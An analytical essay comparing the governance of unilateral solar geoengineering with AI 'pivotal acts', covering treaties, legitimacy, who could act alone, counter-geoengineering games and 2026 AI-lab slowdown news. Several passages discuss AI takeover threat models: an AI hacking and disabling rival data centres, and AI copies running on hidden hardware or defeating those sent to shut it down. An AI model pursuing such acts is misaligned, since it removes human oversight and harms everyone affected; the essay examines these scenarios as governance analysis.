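Martin and Moore, who warned of the free-driver problem, would prohibit unilateral solar geoengineering, but not all solar geoengineering. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* summarises their proposal. They begin with the opening of Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which a heatwave kills twenty million people in India and the Indian government then injects aerosols without waiting for anyone's agreement. Existing law could in theory constrain such a government, but enforcement usually comes after the violation, and a nation facing devastating heat may risk sanctions rather than accept certain catastrophe.

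They therefore propose a treaty devoted to SAI, with binding commitments and an institution to monitor and enforce them. It would prohibit unilateral use, oversee research and require states to decide collectively. To save time, they would place it inside an existing regime, either the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, or the UN's main climate convention. They also insist on transparency, accountability and fair representation, and warn that a treaty without legitimacy could provoke the unilateral action it was meant to prevent.

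Their account of the desperate government creates a problem for their own proposal. If sanctions would not deter that government today, a treaty that adds more sanctions may not deter it either. The treaty would need to offer it something, most obviously a real prospect of joint cooling if its case is strong. A prohibition cannot offer that, which is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to prefer a joint decision.

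For AI, the main proposal for spreading the work comes from Andrew Critch. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he distinguishes a pivotal outcome, a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path, from the way people reach it. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet is much more secure and a network of devices that emit electromagnetic pulses can shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the parts.

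Critch thinks the process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece. He also thinks it would be easier in some ways, because a lab that intends to burn everyone's GPUs frightens its rivals, who then hurry to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. Such a lab also has to employ people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether they might steal a copy of the AI and use it against the company. He claims only that coordination is safer and more practical to attempt, not that humanity will manage it.

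Under Martin and Moore's treaty, states decide on the whole programme together, whereas in Critch's process each participant decides about its own part, and there may never be a moment when anyone can accept or reject the whole. A dozen companies and governments could build the immune system together and still leave most of the people living under it with no more say than if one company had built it. Critch argues mainly about danger and feasibility, and he may well be right about both, but it doesn't follow that a pivotal process would be legitimate.

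### Consent, procedure and results

A decision is legitimate when the people it binds have reason to accept it, which is separate from whether it works. There are three kinds of reason. People may have agreed to the decision, directly or through representatives (consent). They may have lost the argument but had a proper hearing, under known rules, before accountable decision-makers (fair procedure). Or the decision may have turned out well for them (good results). This division is a simplification, but the geoengineering literature contains versions of the first two. Mexico, for instance, has condemned experiments carried out without the consent of states, Indigenous peoples or local communities. Jinnah and Dove interpret this as opposition that depends on whether consent was given. They also describe a principle of justice that affected people should be able to influence decisions, especially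 when the effects fall disproportionately on them.

*The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) compares two experiments that were cancelled after researchers failed to involve local people early enough. In Alameda, California, a team sprayed sea salt from the deck of an old aircraft carrier to study how the particles spread. The team had checked that it was complying with the law but only started to engage the public after the experiment began. The city council stopped the work, even though independent studies found no harm to health or the environment. Researchers at Harvard planned to release a few kilograms of particles in the stratosphere, and the university set up an independent advisory committee beforehand. But this procedure came too late and left out the local people. When the researchers proposed to test the equipment in a Sami area of Sweden,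 Indigenous leaders objected strongly. The team called off the test and later cancelled the whole experiment.

A state that cools the planet alone can claim, at most, the consent of its own citizens. In Robinson's novel the Indian government represents about a sixth of humanity, but the cooling affects everyone. A state could do much more to involve other countries, because SAI takes years to prepare and doesn't depend on secrecy. It could publish its plans, hear objections from countries whose rainfall might change, and offer compensation. But it would still make the final decision itself. Its strongest justification would be good results, which it could begin to demonstrate with a small programme.

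A small coalition does better on procedure, at least for its members, since each can restrain the others. In the earlier example, three states want 0, 0.5 and 1.5°C of cooling. If the second and third form a club and settle on 1.0°C, the squared gaps sum to 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, much less than the 3.25 when the third state sets the level alone and slightly more than the 1.25 from a majority vote of all three. But the state outside the club bears two thirds of the remaining damage. A club of the first two states would achieve nothing, because the third would still set the level. A coalition is therefore useful only if it includes the state most inclined to act, whether or not that state deserves a seat.

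A company has the weakest claim. It answers to its shareholders, and its customers can choose whether to buy, but most of the people affected are neither. A government licence would add only one country's procedure. In January 2023, after a start-up called Make Sunsets carried out small releases in Mexico, the Mexican government announced a ban on large-scale solar geoengineering, citing among other things a lack of consultation. The firm that sells office-work AI in the earlier example is in a similar position.

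A pivotal act can't be justified by consent, because its purpose is to override people who want to go on building AI. It can't be justified by procedure either, because a developer that announced its plan and invited objections would give its rivals time to stop it. Only good results could justify it, and nobody can confirm those until afterwards. Even then the evidence would be poor. A successful act would prevent the disaster, so people who had doubted the danger would see only that their computers had been destroyed.

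A defender could reply that everyone would have consented if they had understood that they were about to die. But this claim rests on the actor's own estimate of the danger, so it adds nothing to the argument from results. A better reply is that a legislature could authorise an emergency act in advance, under published conditions. This procedure would give a say only to the citizens of that country, and it would make surprise much harder. As a pivotal act gained legitimacy, it would increasingly resemble law enforcement.

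### Objections to giving everyone a say

The obvious objection to a universal process is the heat-stricken government's complaint that it gives a veto to the countries that suffer least. In the three-state example, if every state must agree, the state that wants no cooling can hold the level at zero. The squared gaps add up to 0 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5, which is better than letting one state set the level but worse than the club or the majority vote. Almost all of the damage falls on the third state, which wanted the most cooling. The measure also gives a dislike of cooling the same weight as a need for it, so it understates the third state's loss if people there are dying of heat.

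A majority vote would avoid this problem. The objection also assumes that the countries opposed to cooling are those that suffer least from warming, but the pattern at the United Nations has been different. Jinnah and Dove describe talks at the 2024 UN Environment Assembly, where the African Group said solar geoengineering posed "severe and maybe even existential risks" and the United States opposed a non-use agreement. Governments couldn't even agree to ask for a report on options for a public collection of existing information. The sponsors withdrew the proposal before a vote, as other sponsors had done with a similar one in 2019.

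A veto also has opposite effects in the two cases, because it leaves the default in place. No state is cooling the planet, so a failure to agree on SAI works almost like a ban, whereas companies are already building more powerful AI and will continue if governments fail to agree on limits. Someone who wants caution can therefore be fairly relaxed about deadlock over geoengineering but not over AI. This explains better than any difference in values why MIRI wants a coalition that would enforce a halt on countries that refuse to join.

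The usual alternative to a universal process is a club of powerful states, which Horton counts as unilateral if it ignores everyone else. By that standard, an AI agreement between the United States and China would be unilateral if it ignored other states. A club can improve its standing by publishing its rules, letting any state join on equal terms and listening to states that stay out. Martin and Moore's plan to use an existing treaty body goes further, because most of the affected states already belong to it.

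Yudkowsky made a different objection in the comments under Critch's post. He asked what Critch's secure internet and pulse emitters would mean in detail, including who would run the emitters, how the operators would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suggested that the answer would look like a world dictatorship, and said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank that such things are scary. A plan can sound gentler because its author has left it vague. Another commenter made the same point, suggesting that a working emitter might amount to a missile with a small explosion, and asked how often the system would fire at the wrong target and what would happen if it was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China.

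Yudkowsky is right that force is no milder when many parties share the work. Any process that can stop an unwilling government from building AI needs surveillance and, in the end, violence or the threat of it. But his comparison leaves out the two grounds on which a pivotal act fails. If states agree on rules and publish them, a government can avoid force by complying, an option Yudkowsky later demanded, and can dispute accusations against it. His demand for detail was reasonable, and MIRI has since taken it up in its draft treaty.

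### Joint restraint on AI in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to say publicly that they should slow down. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out in July. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

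At the end of November Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller internal research continued and would make up for part of the delay. Amodei said that voluntary measures were not enough and that only legislation would make every company comply. He asked Congress to make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders replied a few hours later by proposing to cap how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence and to raise the cap as safety methods improve.

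The article's Chinese version, *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that Amodei wants a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, while OpenAI did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The companies cannot easily form a club of their own, because rivals who agreed among themselves to slow down might be breaking competition law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

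Critics suspect that AI companies want a club out of self-interest. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules that would protect it from competitors. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. He has a point about procedure, but public argument in the United States doesn't give people in other countries a vote, and a national regulator can consent only for its own country.

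Talks between governments have produced less. In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thought the results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

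Events over the next two months mostly support his view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) that there was no commitment to slow development. Six days after the speech, Washington restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

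Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent reported one specific agreement, that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both his statement and the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi spoke only of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Until both governments publish the same text, these reports are better evidence of a shared attitude than of a rule.

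White House officials also met six firms on 3 December that had signed an accord on internal controls, and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the firms agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. These are steps towards accountability, but only the companies and one government are making the decisions.

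None of this is a joint decision by those affected. It most resembles the early stage of what Critch calls a pivotal process, in which several actors each do a part. It also shows the difficulty of such a process, because the parts that would bind anyone are still missing.

### What would favour prohibition

The choice between prohibition and joint decision depends partly on whether people can learn enough before they commit. The Amsterdam group's case for prohibition would become much stronger if models kept failing to predict the regional effects of volcanic eruptions, since this would suggest that people could learn little about a large geoengineering programme from a small one. If the predictions held up, a joint body could approve small steps and stop if later evidence was unfavourable.

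For AI, the comparable evidence is whether outsiders can predict a new model's behaviour before its developer uses it. OpenAI's plan relies on such predictions, because its first condition for raising the cap is that humans can see and understand what a model is doing. If evaluators kept missing dangerous behaviour that showed up later, a joint body would have no sound basis for approving anything, and prohibition would be the better rule. MIRI believes this is already the case, so it rejects even a project under tight international control.

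The preferences of the most exposed countries should also count heavily. African governments are now asking for non-use, so a prohibition on SAI has more consent behind it than any plan to deploy. But a ban also binds people, and *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?*, from the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering, argues for broader participation in shaping one. If those same governments asked for cooling after several lethal summers, a prohibition that kept it from them would lose most of its claim to represent the people affected.

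Political failure is harder to interpret. Biermann and colleagues could cite the collapsed UN talks as proof that governments cannot manage geoengineering together, but a non-use agreement also requires governments to agree. The case for prohibition would be stronger with evidence that governments can agree to ban something even when they cannot agree on how to manage it. The reported understanding on military AI is a small example, since Trump and Xi seem to have found it easier to rule out autonomous attacks than to discuss how fast either country should build AI. It would be more convincing if the two governments put the understanding in writing and kept to it when doing so put them at a disadvantage.

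## How many actors could do it alone

A ban on unilateral cooling is more urgent if dozens of actors could break it than if only two could. Joshua Horton has argued for fifteen years that people exaggerate the danger of a lone deployer. The later version of his argument is better supported but less reassuring.

### The "myth" of the lone deployer

Horton (2011), in *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, called the fear of unilateral deployment "largely misplaced". He thought it came from unexamined assumptions, and that states would in fact face pressure to cooperate. He also thought the fear had done harm by discouraging field trials and contributing to moratoria under the treaties on ocean dumping and biodiversity.

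Horton's core argument, which he gave in a mailing-list message before the paper came out, is that a state can't choose the climate by itself. The result also depends on whether others are cooling the planet too, how fast the world cuts emissions and, most importantly, whether anyone takes countermeasures. A state that wants a particular result therefore needs the others to cooperate.

This shows that other states could spoil a lone programme, but they might choose not to, because countermeasures cost money and carry risks. A desperate enough government may also accept an unpredictable result because it prefers any cooling to none. Horton's later work with Wake Smith and David Keith addresses the more answerable question of who could keep going if others did try to stop them.

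### Ten states, then two

*Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* counts an actor as able to deploy only if it could do so without substantial help and against substantial opposition, since with enough help almost anyone could take part. The paper assumes a programme that achieves 1°C of cooling by 2050, a scenario it calls PLUS (planetary, large-scale, uninterrupted and speedy). This would cool the planet by about half a degree per decade, more than twice as fast as it is now warming. The paper doesn't consider the scenario sensible, but uses it because some influential commentators are considering something similar and because it marks the outer limit of what seems politically realistic.

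The programme needs aircraft that can carry heavy loads and engines that keep burning in thin air. Only established aerospace companies could design and build them, and the paper traces these companies to ten states: the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the largest corporations and the richest individuals might be able to pay. But aerospace companies depend on their governments as customers, so they would almost certainly refuse a billionaire's order if their government objected.

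Ten countries may be too many if "without help" is taken literally. On the paper's list of leading manufacturers, only the United States, France, Germany, Russia and China have both an airframe maker and an engine maker. Britain and Japan appear only for engines, and Canada, India and Brazil only for airframes. The paper concedes that no country is fully self-sufficient, but also notes that an unforeseen invention could let other companies enter the industry, which would make the list longer.

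A deployer would also need airbases in the tropics or subtropics of both hemispheres, but this eliminates hardly any of the ten. Six have access to such bases now, although Russia's access depends partly on its base in Syria. India may be close enough to the equator to manage, and Germany, Japan and Canada are rich enough to arrange access.

The paper narrows the list from ten states to two by asking which could withstand opposition. It argues that the United States and China are so far ahead of other states that only they could run such a programme over strong objections, and that either could stop any of the other eight. In 2023, adjusted for price differences, China's economy was worth about $33 trillion, the American one $27 trillion and India's, the third largest, $13 trillion. On military spending, however, China was closer to Russia than to the United States. The United States spent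 $916 billion, China $269 billion and Russia $109 billion. The claim that there are exactly two superpowers therefore rests more on economic size than on military spending, and the paper assumes it will stay true until at least the middle of the century.

They use India to show what opposition could involve. Its drug industry, which supplies much of the world, relies on Chinese ingredients that Beijing could cut off at little cost to itself. Its armed forces rely on Russian equipment and spare parts, and Russia increasingly relies on China. Its digital infrastructure is vulnerable to cyberattack. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel, India cools the planet alone, but on this analysis its government would probably have to stop if Washington and Beijing both wanted it to.

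If the two superpowers agreed to support a programme, nobody else could stop it. If they disagreed, the outcome would be unknowable, according to the 2025 paper, and the dispute could help set off a war. Neither government has an official position on SAI. The paper is therefore reassuring about small rogue states, but it doesn't rule out a lone deployer, since it names two candidates.

### Three Cold War cases

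The authors test their reasoning on three Cold War disputes about activities that might harm something the whole world shares.

In Antarctica, both superpowers wanted scientific research to continue, but seven countries claimed parts of the continent. At a conference in 1959, twelve countries agreed to set the claims aside, and the research went ahead. Argentina, Chile and Australia had resisted the wording until the Soviet Union tacitly accepted it and the United States pressed them in public.

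In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France and China refused to join. France announced a move to underground tests in 1974, after years of protest and after Australia and New Zealand sued it at the International Court of Justice. China moved its tests underground in 1980.

Project West Ford was an American military plan to put hundreds of millions of copper needles into orbit and bounce radio signals off them. The first launch, in 1961, failed to release the needles properly. The Soviet Union then proposed letting other states veto such experiments, and threatened to destroy the next experiment by orbiting needles in the opposite direction. The United States went ahead in 1963, and the Soviet Union only complained. Later that year both countries accepted a French compromise that required states to consult others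 before a risky experiment but not to get their permission.

The paper claims only that these cases make its view plausible at first sight, which seems right, since it picks three cases that fit. The nuclear case is less encouraging than the paper suggests. France kept testing in the atmosphere for eleven years after the superpowers banned such tests, and China for seventeen. A middle power that cooled the planet for that long would have changed the climate considerably. France and probably China also stopped partly because the United States secretly helped them to test underground, so they gave up very little. A country that needs cooling has no such substitute, unless others offer to cool the planet jointly.

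### Whether a capable state would want to

Even a state that could deploy alone might decide against it because, as Horton argued against the free-driver model, it would face penalties promptly, while the benefits would arrive slowly and be shared by everyone. Writing for SRM360, he finds it easier to imagine a powerful country that wanted cooling forming a coalition or seeking a global agreement than acting alone.

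A rough calculation supports him. Heninger put one large country's net gain from SAI at about $10 billion a year. If sanctions cost India 0.1% of its $13 trillion economy, it would lose $13 billion a year, more than the gain. But a government whose people are dying of heat may give less weight to financial losses. The calculation also assumes that other countries would impose sanctions, and some might quietly welcome the cooling.

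*Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (November 2026), from Harvard's Salata Institute, reports a researcher's similar conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature, which is a more cautious claim than calling the idea a "myth".

The cost-benefit argument assumes that the deployer wants a cooler climate. *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, argues that states and companies are increasingly pursuing geoengineering for strategic advantage. An oil exporter might want it as an excuse to keep selling oil. Horton himself describes another motive in *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* (2026), where he argues that a conspicuous and exclusive programme could signal a country's power and pre-eminence. This prestige would go to the deployer alone and could come with the first flights, long before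 the climate responded. It would also shrink if the deployer shared the programme with a coalition. This undermines the argument that incentives favour cooperation, at least for a superpower that cares about status.

In contrast, *Solar Geoengineering at a Standstill* (Global Policy Journal, 2024) describes SAI's military and commercial prospects as limited and notes that almost all states have ignored it. That was a fair description of the technology, but a government could still pursue SAI because it wrongly expects an advantage.

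### Smaller programmes and bad judgment

The figure of two states applies only to the PLUS scenario. Horton, Smith and Keith suggest that being able to start a programme may matter more than being able to complete it. A state could begin with a programme large enough to change the stratosphere measurably but small enough for the state to claim that it did no significant harm across borders. All ten states could do this, and the superpowers might not care enough to stop them. Once the flights had begun, governments' positions would shift in one direction or the other.

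A programme limited to the Arctic and Antarctic could use modified versions of existing aircraft, according to SRM360, because the particles don't have to go as high near the poles. It would cost less to set up than a global one but use the material less efficiently.

Some writers think the list is longer. In *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, Martin and Moore (2025) think many states and even some non-state actors could afford SAI. This is compatible with Horton's view, because paying for aircraft is easier than getting anyone to build them. In *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, Reynolds and Wagner explore how non-state actors could avoid using aircraft by releasing particles from many small high-altitude balloons. But if each balloon carried ten kilograms, releasing a million tonnes a year would take a hundred million flights.

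The start-ups now working on SAI are tiny by comparison. Make Sunsets had $527,318 in cash at the start of December 2026 and took in $10,328 in November, according to unaudited company figures in Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026). A full programme at $10 billion a year would use up that cash in less than half an hour. The campaign group Geoengineering Monitor reports that Stardust Solutions, an Israeli and American company, has raised $60 million for outdoor experiments, the largest funding round in the field so far, which would pay for about two days. The companies do have the motive, though. Luke Iseman, who co-founded Make Sunsets, told Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it".

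Leaders may also misjudge their situation. Horton concedes that decision-makers are not always rational, but he expects anyone planning years of cooling to have weighed the drawbacks at least roughly. A simulation at Queen Mary University of London suggests how they could get this wrong. Chip.pl's *Chcieli przetestować sposób na ochłodzenie Ziemi. W symulacjach doprowadziło to do wojny* (2026), drawing on a report in *Wired*, describes how scientists, military people and former officials played governments, companies and campaign groups. The American and Chinese teams rejected any rule that might restrict their own research or help their rival. The talks broke down into accusations after news of suspicious research flights, and the teams left convinced, sometimes wrongly, that their rivals had secret programmes.

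People playing roles for a day may be more reckless than real governments. But the exercise shows a route to unilateral deployment that Horton's cost-benefit argument leaves out. A state that believes its rival is about to deploy may think it can only choose between going first and going second.

### The same tests for AI

Horton's work suggests three tests for a would-be lone actor: whether it has the technical means, could withstand opposition, and has a motive. He does not apply them to AI, so the application to AI that follows is an inference.

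Several companies already have the technical means to release a powerful AI system alone. Four big labs are at the frontier, and MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024 to June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

Those leads are weak evidence of how much better the leader was, since a slightly higher score is enough to take first place. They may also exclude unreleased systems that companies use internally. Still, they suggest that when one developer gains a dangerous ability, several others will have it within months. Open models, whose developers publish the files for anyone to run, add more actors. If they reached the same ability a year later, only a handful of companies would have it during that year, and then anyone with enough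 hardware would. The list of actors capable of SAI should change slowly, because aircraft take a decade or more to develop.

Probably no actor could carry out a pivotal act alone today. No developer has publicly shown a system that could do anything close to burning all GPUs, Yudkowsky's yardstick for such an act. Hacking looks like the most plausible route for systems similar to today's, because data centres run on software. An AI that was very good at it might shut down a rival's data centre for days or weeks. To end the risk period, it would have to reach every large data centre in the world, including military ones with no internet connection, and then keep the owners from repairing them or buying new chips. Skill at hacking would not be enough to do this.

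The second test is whether the actor could withstand opposition, and today a company would fail it. Its data centres are large, have known addresses and need a lot of electricity, and its home government could cut the power or arrest the managers. A company would therefore need at least its government's tolerance, and would still face opposition from the other superpower. By this reasoning, the two states most able to act alone are the same as for SAI.

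But the reasoning could fail for AI. A fleet of high-altitude aircraft doesn't protect its owner from sanctions or missiles, so an SAI deployer must already be powerful. A sufficiently capable AI might also provide the power, through cyberattacks, new weapons or better planning. An actor that passed the technical test for a pivotal act might pass the power test too, because the act consists of overcoming opposition. Horton, Smith and Keith can count superpowers using economic and military statistics, but nobody could count potential pivotal actors that way.

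An ordinary AI release reverses the incentives of SAI, because the revenue arrives quickly and goes to the company, while the harm is uncertain and mostly falls on other people. A pivotal act is closer to SAI, since everyone would share the benefit of survival and the actor would face the retaliation. But a successful act might leave nobody able to retaliate, and it would give the actor lasting dominance. A developer who thought everyone was about to die might also not care about the penalties. Incentives are therefore a weaker safeguard against a pivotal act than against unilateral cooling.

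### Companies that built first

Horton, Smith and Keith can count states and ignore companies because governments buy the aircraft and treat aerospace manufacturers as strategic assets. Northeastern University's *Toward Dangerous US Unilateralism on Solar Geoengineering* also focuses on a government, warning that a federally coordinated research programme would let the United States shape the technology by itself.

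Companies built frontier AI first, largely for private customers, and governments are now trying to catch up. A government would have to take over a developer or persuade one to help in order to carry out a pivotal act, and it would have to know what was happening inside several private companies to prevent one.

AI companies still depend on governments, which can withhold the chips, electricity and permits they need. But a government has to decide to use that power. An aerospace company that depends on military orders will usually refuse a project its government dislikes without being told to, whereas an AI company will usually carry on until somebody stops it. So counting only states, as Horton does, gives too low a figure for AI, because it leaves out frontier developers whose governments aren't paying close attention.

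### Signs that a lone AI actor had become possible

The earliest warning would be one developer staying well ahead for a year while its rivals tried hard to catch up, which would break the pattern of the last few years. This might happen if AI began to speed up its own development at one company before the others. Public rankings could miss the lead because unreleased systems count too. To matter, the lead would also have to last longer than the act would take to prepare and carry out.

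Stronger evidence would come from testing what a system can do. The most relevant test would be a controlled exercise in which an AI disabled many different, well-defended data centres, including some without an internet connection, and kept them disabled while their owners tried to recover. Success against a single network would be much weaker evidence, because a pivotal act fails if even a few capable rivals survive it.

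The clearest sign that a company could act without its government's tolerance would be that the government could no longer shut it down. This might happen if copies of the company's AI were running on hardware that officials couldn't find, or if the AI could defeat the people sent to switch it off. Until then, a company can act alone only if its government tolerates it, so the candidates for a pivotal act are the United States, China and whichever companies they allow to proceed.

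## How others would respond

A state might decide against cooling the planet alone if other states could cancel the cooling. A pivotal act is different because rivals who wait until it has succeeded may be unable to respond, which gives them a reason to strike first.

### From shaming to cancelling the cooling

*Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means* (Parker, Horton and Keith, 2018) sets out the possible responses. Opponents would probably begin with persuasion, public shaming and trade sanctions, which might often be enough. If these failed, they could turn to cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation, which strategists call "grey zone" conflict because it goes beyond diplomacy but does not involve regular armed forces. If the deployer still carried on, only military action would be sure to stop the flights. But a state that could withstand all this pressure would probably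 be a great power, and attacking it could start a major war, so the deployer might reasonably doubt that anyone would attack.

Counter-geoengineering would give opponents an option between sanctions and war. Parker and colleagues describe two kinds. A state could release an agent that warms the planet, such as a strong greenhouse gas ("countervailing"), or it could remove the cooling particles or make them inert ("neutralizing"). A warming agent would work against any method of cooling, while a neutralizing agent would have to suit the particles used. Parker and colleagues expect neutralizing to be the better strategy because it only undoes what the deployer did, which leaves less room for miscalculation and would probably look less hostile. They don't count shooting down the deployer's aircraft as counter-geoengineering, since that would be military action.

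The threat is useful only if the deployer believes it, and the paper gives three conditions for that. Countering must be cheap compared with the harm the countering state expects from the cooling, though it can cost much more than the cooling. Its side effects on health and the environment must be acceptable. And the countering agent must not last much longer in the atmosphere than the particles it cancels. Sulphur hexafluoride, a very strong greenhouse gas, fails the third condition because it stays in the atmosphere for more than 3,000 years and would keep warming the planet long after the cooling had stopped. The countering state must also let the deployer know it is ready to act. Nobody has developed a suitable agent, and according to the paper, researchers would first have to find out whether any substance can meet all three conditions.

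### A game in which the threat works

Parker and colleagues use a simple game to show how such a threat could prevent a lone deployment. State A decides whether to cool the planet, then state B decides whether to counter. Each knows the other's preferences, and neither can commit in advance. The paper only ranks the outcomes, so the numbers below are illustrative.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
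| A does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A cools the planet and B accepts it | 5 | −6 |
| A cools the planet and B counters | −4 | −5 |

If A has already started, B loses 6 by accepting the cooling and 5 by countering it, so B counters. A can foresee this, and since it would lose 4 by acting and nothing by waiting, it does nothing. B can therefore veto the cooling without releasing anything.

B would lose its veto if countering cost slightly more. At a cost of 7, B would rather accept the cooling, so A would go ahead. B could still bluff, because A may not know B's costs. If A thinks B will counter with probability p, A expects 5(1 − p) − 4p = 5 − 9p from acting. This is positive when p is below 5/9, so to deter A, B has to convince it that the chance of countering is at least about 56%.

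Parker and colleagues see some advantages in such a veto. It would force A to negotiate, and B could refuse any cooling until A firmly committed to cutting its emissions. B could also make a more limited threat, such as countering only if A refused to change the programme's design or share control of it. The two would have time to negotiate, because a single flight has no detectable effect on the climate and both cooling and countering would take months or years to matter, whereas leaders in a nuclear crisis may have only minutes to decide.

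But the veto would work equally well against a programme that nearly every country had agreed to, including one run by the treaty body that Martin and Moore propose. A single country could use it to extort concessions from people facing a climate emergency. Neither side would know how determined the other was, and each might keep escalating in the hope that the other would back down. Parker and colleagues warn that increasing amounts of cooling and warming could endanger everyone.

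### When both sides go ahead

Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz (2019), in *Strategic implications of counter-geoengineering*, study a game in which the two countries choose at the same time, so A can no longer decide whether to cool and then wait for B's reaction. If B expects too much cooling, it adds some warming, since the first small amount costs almost nothing. A expects this and cools more, which leads B to warm more. The escalation stops only because each further step costs more than the last. Heyen et al. call the result a "climate clash".

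In their model, a country's losses grow with the square of the gap between the temperature it wants and the one it gets, and its costs grow with the square of its own effort. They estimate the size of both from published data, and estimate that the two countries would on average want 2.1°C of cooling. With these figures, countries that don't cooperate clash whenever the amounts of cooling they want differ by more than about 0.8°C.

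Suppose B wants no cooling and A wants 4.2°C. This example is not in the paper, but the paper's formulas and estimates give the following losses in billions of dollars.

| Outcome | Net cooling | A's loss | B's loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cools alone and B cannot counter | 2.9°C | 50 | 74 | 124 |
| Climate clash | 1.7°C | 176 | 82 | 258 |
| Moratorium on both cooling and warming | 0°C | 158 | 0 | 158 |
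| Joint cooling | 1.9°C | 52 | 35 | 87 |

If B can't counter, A has no reason to agree to anything, because it loses slightly less by acting alone than by cooling jointly. Once B can counter, A faces the clash if there is no agreement, so it would accept either joint cooling or a moratorium. B would also accept either, but prefers the moratorium. Heyen and colleagues assume that the countries end up with the moratorium when they disagree about which treaty they want, because doing nothing is the natural default. The ability to counter therefore protects B completely, but the total loss rises from 124 to 158.

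A could do better by paying B to agree to joint cooling. Compared with the moratorium, joint cooling saves A 106 and costs B 35, so any payment between these amounts would leave both better off. The model rules out payments because governments often find them politically unacceptable, but this seems too strict when A could save about three times what B would lose.

Heyen and colleagues find that, in the cases they examine, countermeasures help when fear of a clash pushes a would-be free driver into joint cooling, or when the countries want such different climates that not intervening at all is better than letting one of them decide. Countermeasures do harm when they replace a tolerable deployment by one country with a moratorium or a clash. A clash is more likely when climate damage is small compared with the cost of intervening, or when warming is either far cheaper or far more expensive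 than cooling.

Lehmann (2023), in *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements*, gives a smaller example of the waste. Hot countries want the planet 2°C cooler and cold countries want it 1°C warmer. Without an agreement, the hot countries cool it by 5/3°C and the cold ones warm it by 4/3°C. The planet ends up 1/3°C cooler, with nine times the effort needed. Both sides would be better off if they agreed from the start to cool it by 1/3°C.

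In Lehmann's model, each side keeps such an agreement because breaking it would bring back the clash. If countries think geoengineering is very risky, they use less of it even in a clash, so the clash is a milder punishment and the agreement is less stable. This result assumes that each side can see what the other does, and Lehmann notes that the incentives change radically if cheating can go unnoticed.

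### A laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested the free-driver theory on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students played for money in teams of two, and the instructions never mentioned the climate. Each team played 25 rounds, the first ten against one other team and the last fifteen in a group of six teams.

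In each group of six teams, two wanted a total of 2 units of "production", two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each team started every round with 150 points. It lost 4 points for each unit of its own effort and 10 for each unit of difference between the group's total and the total it wanted. Teams could always add to the total, and in half of the sessions they could also subtract from it, which represented counter-geoengineering.

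When teams could only add, the results closely matched the free-driver theory. A team that wanted 10 units gained by adding more as long as the total was below 10, since each unit cost it 4 points and saved it 10. The average total was 9.8. Together the teams earned 82% of the maximum possible, slightly less than the 87% that the theory predicted.

When teams could also subtract, theory predicted that those with extreme preferences would push as hard as they could in opposite directions. The group would spend 66 units of effort to reach a total of 6, the best total for the group as a whole, and would earn 67% of the maximum. The average total was 5.97, but the teams earned only 34% of the maximum. The total was exactly 6 in 4.4% of cases, zero or below in about 23%, and at least 15 in about 16%.

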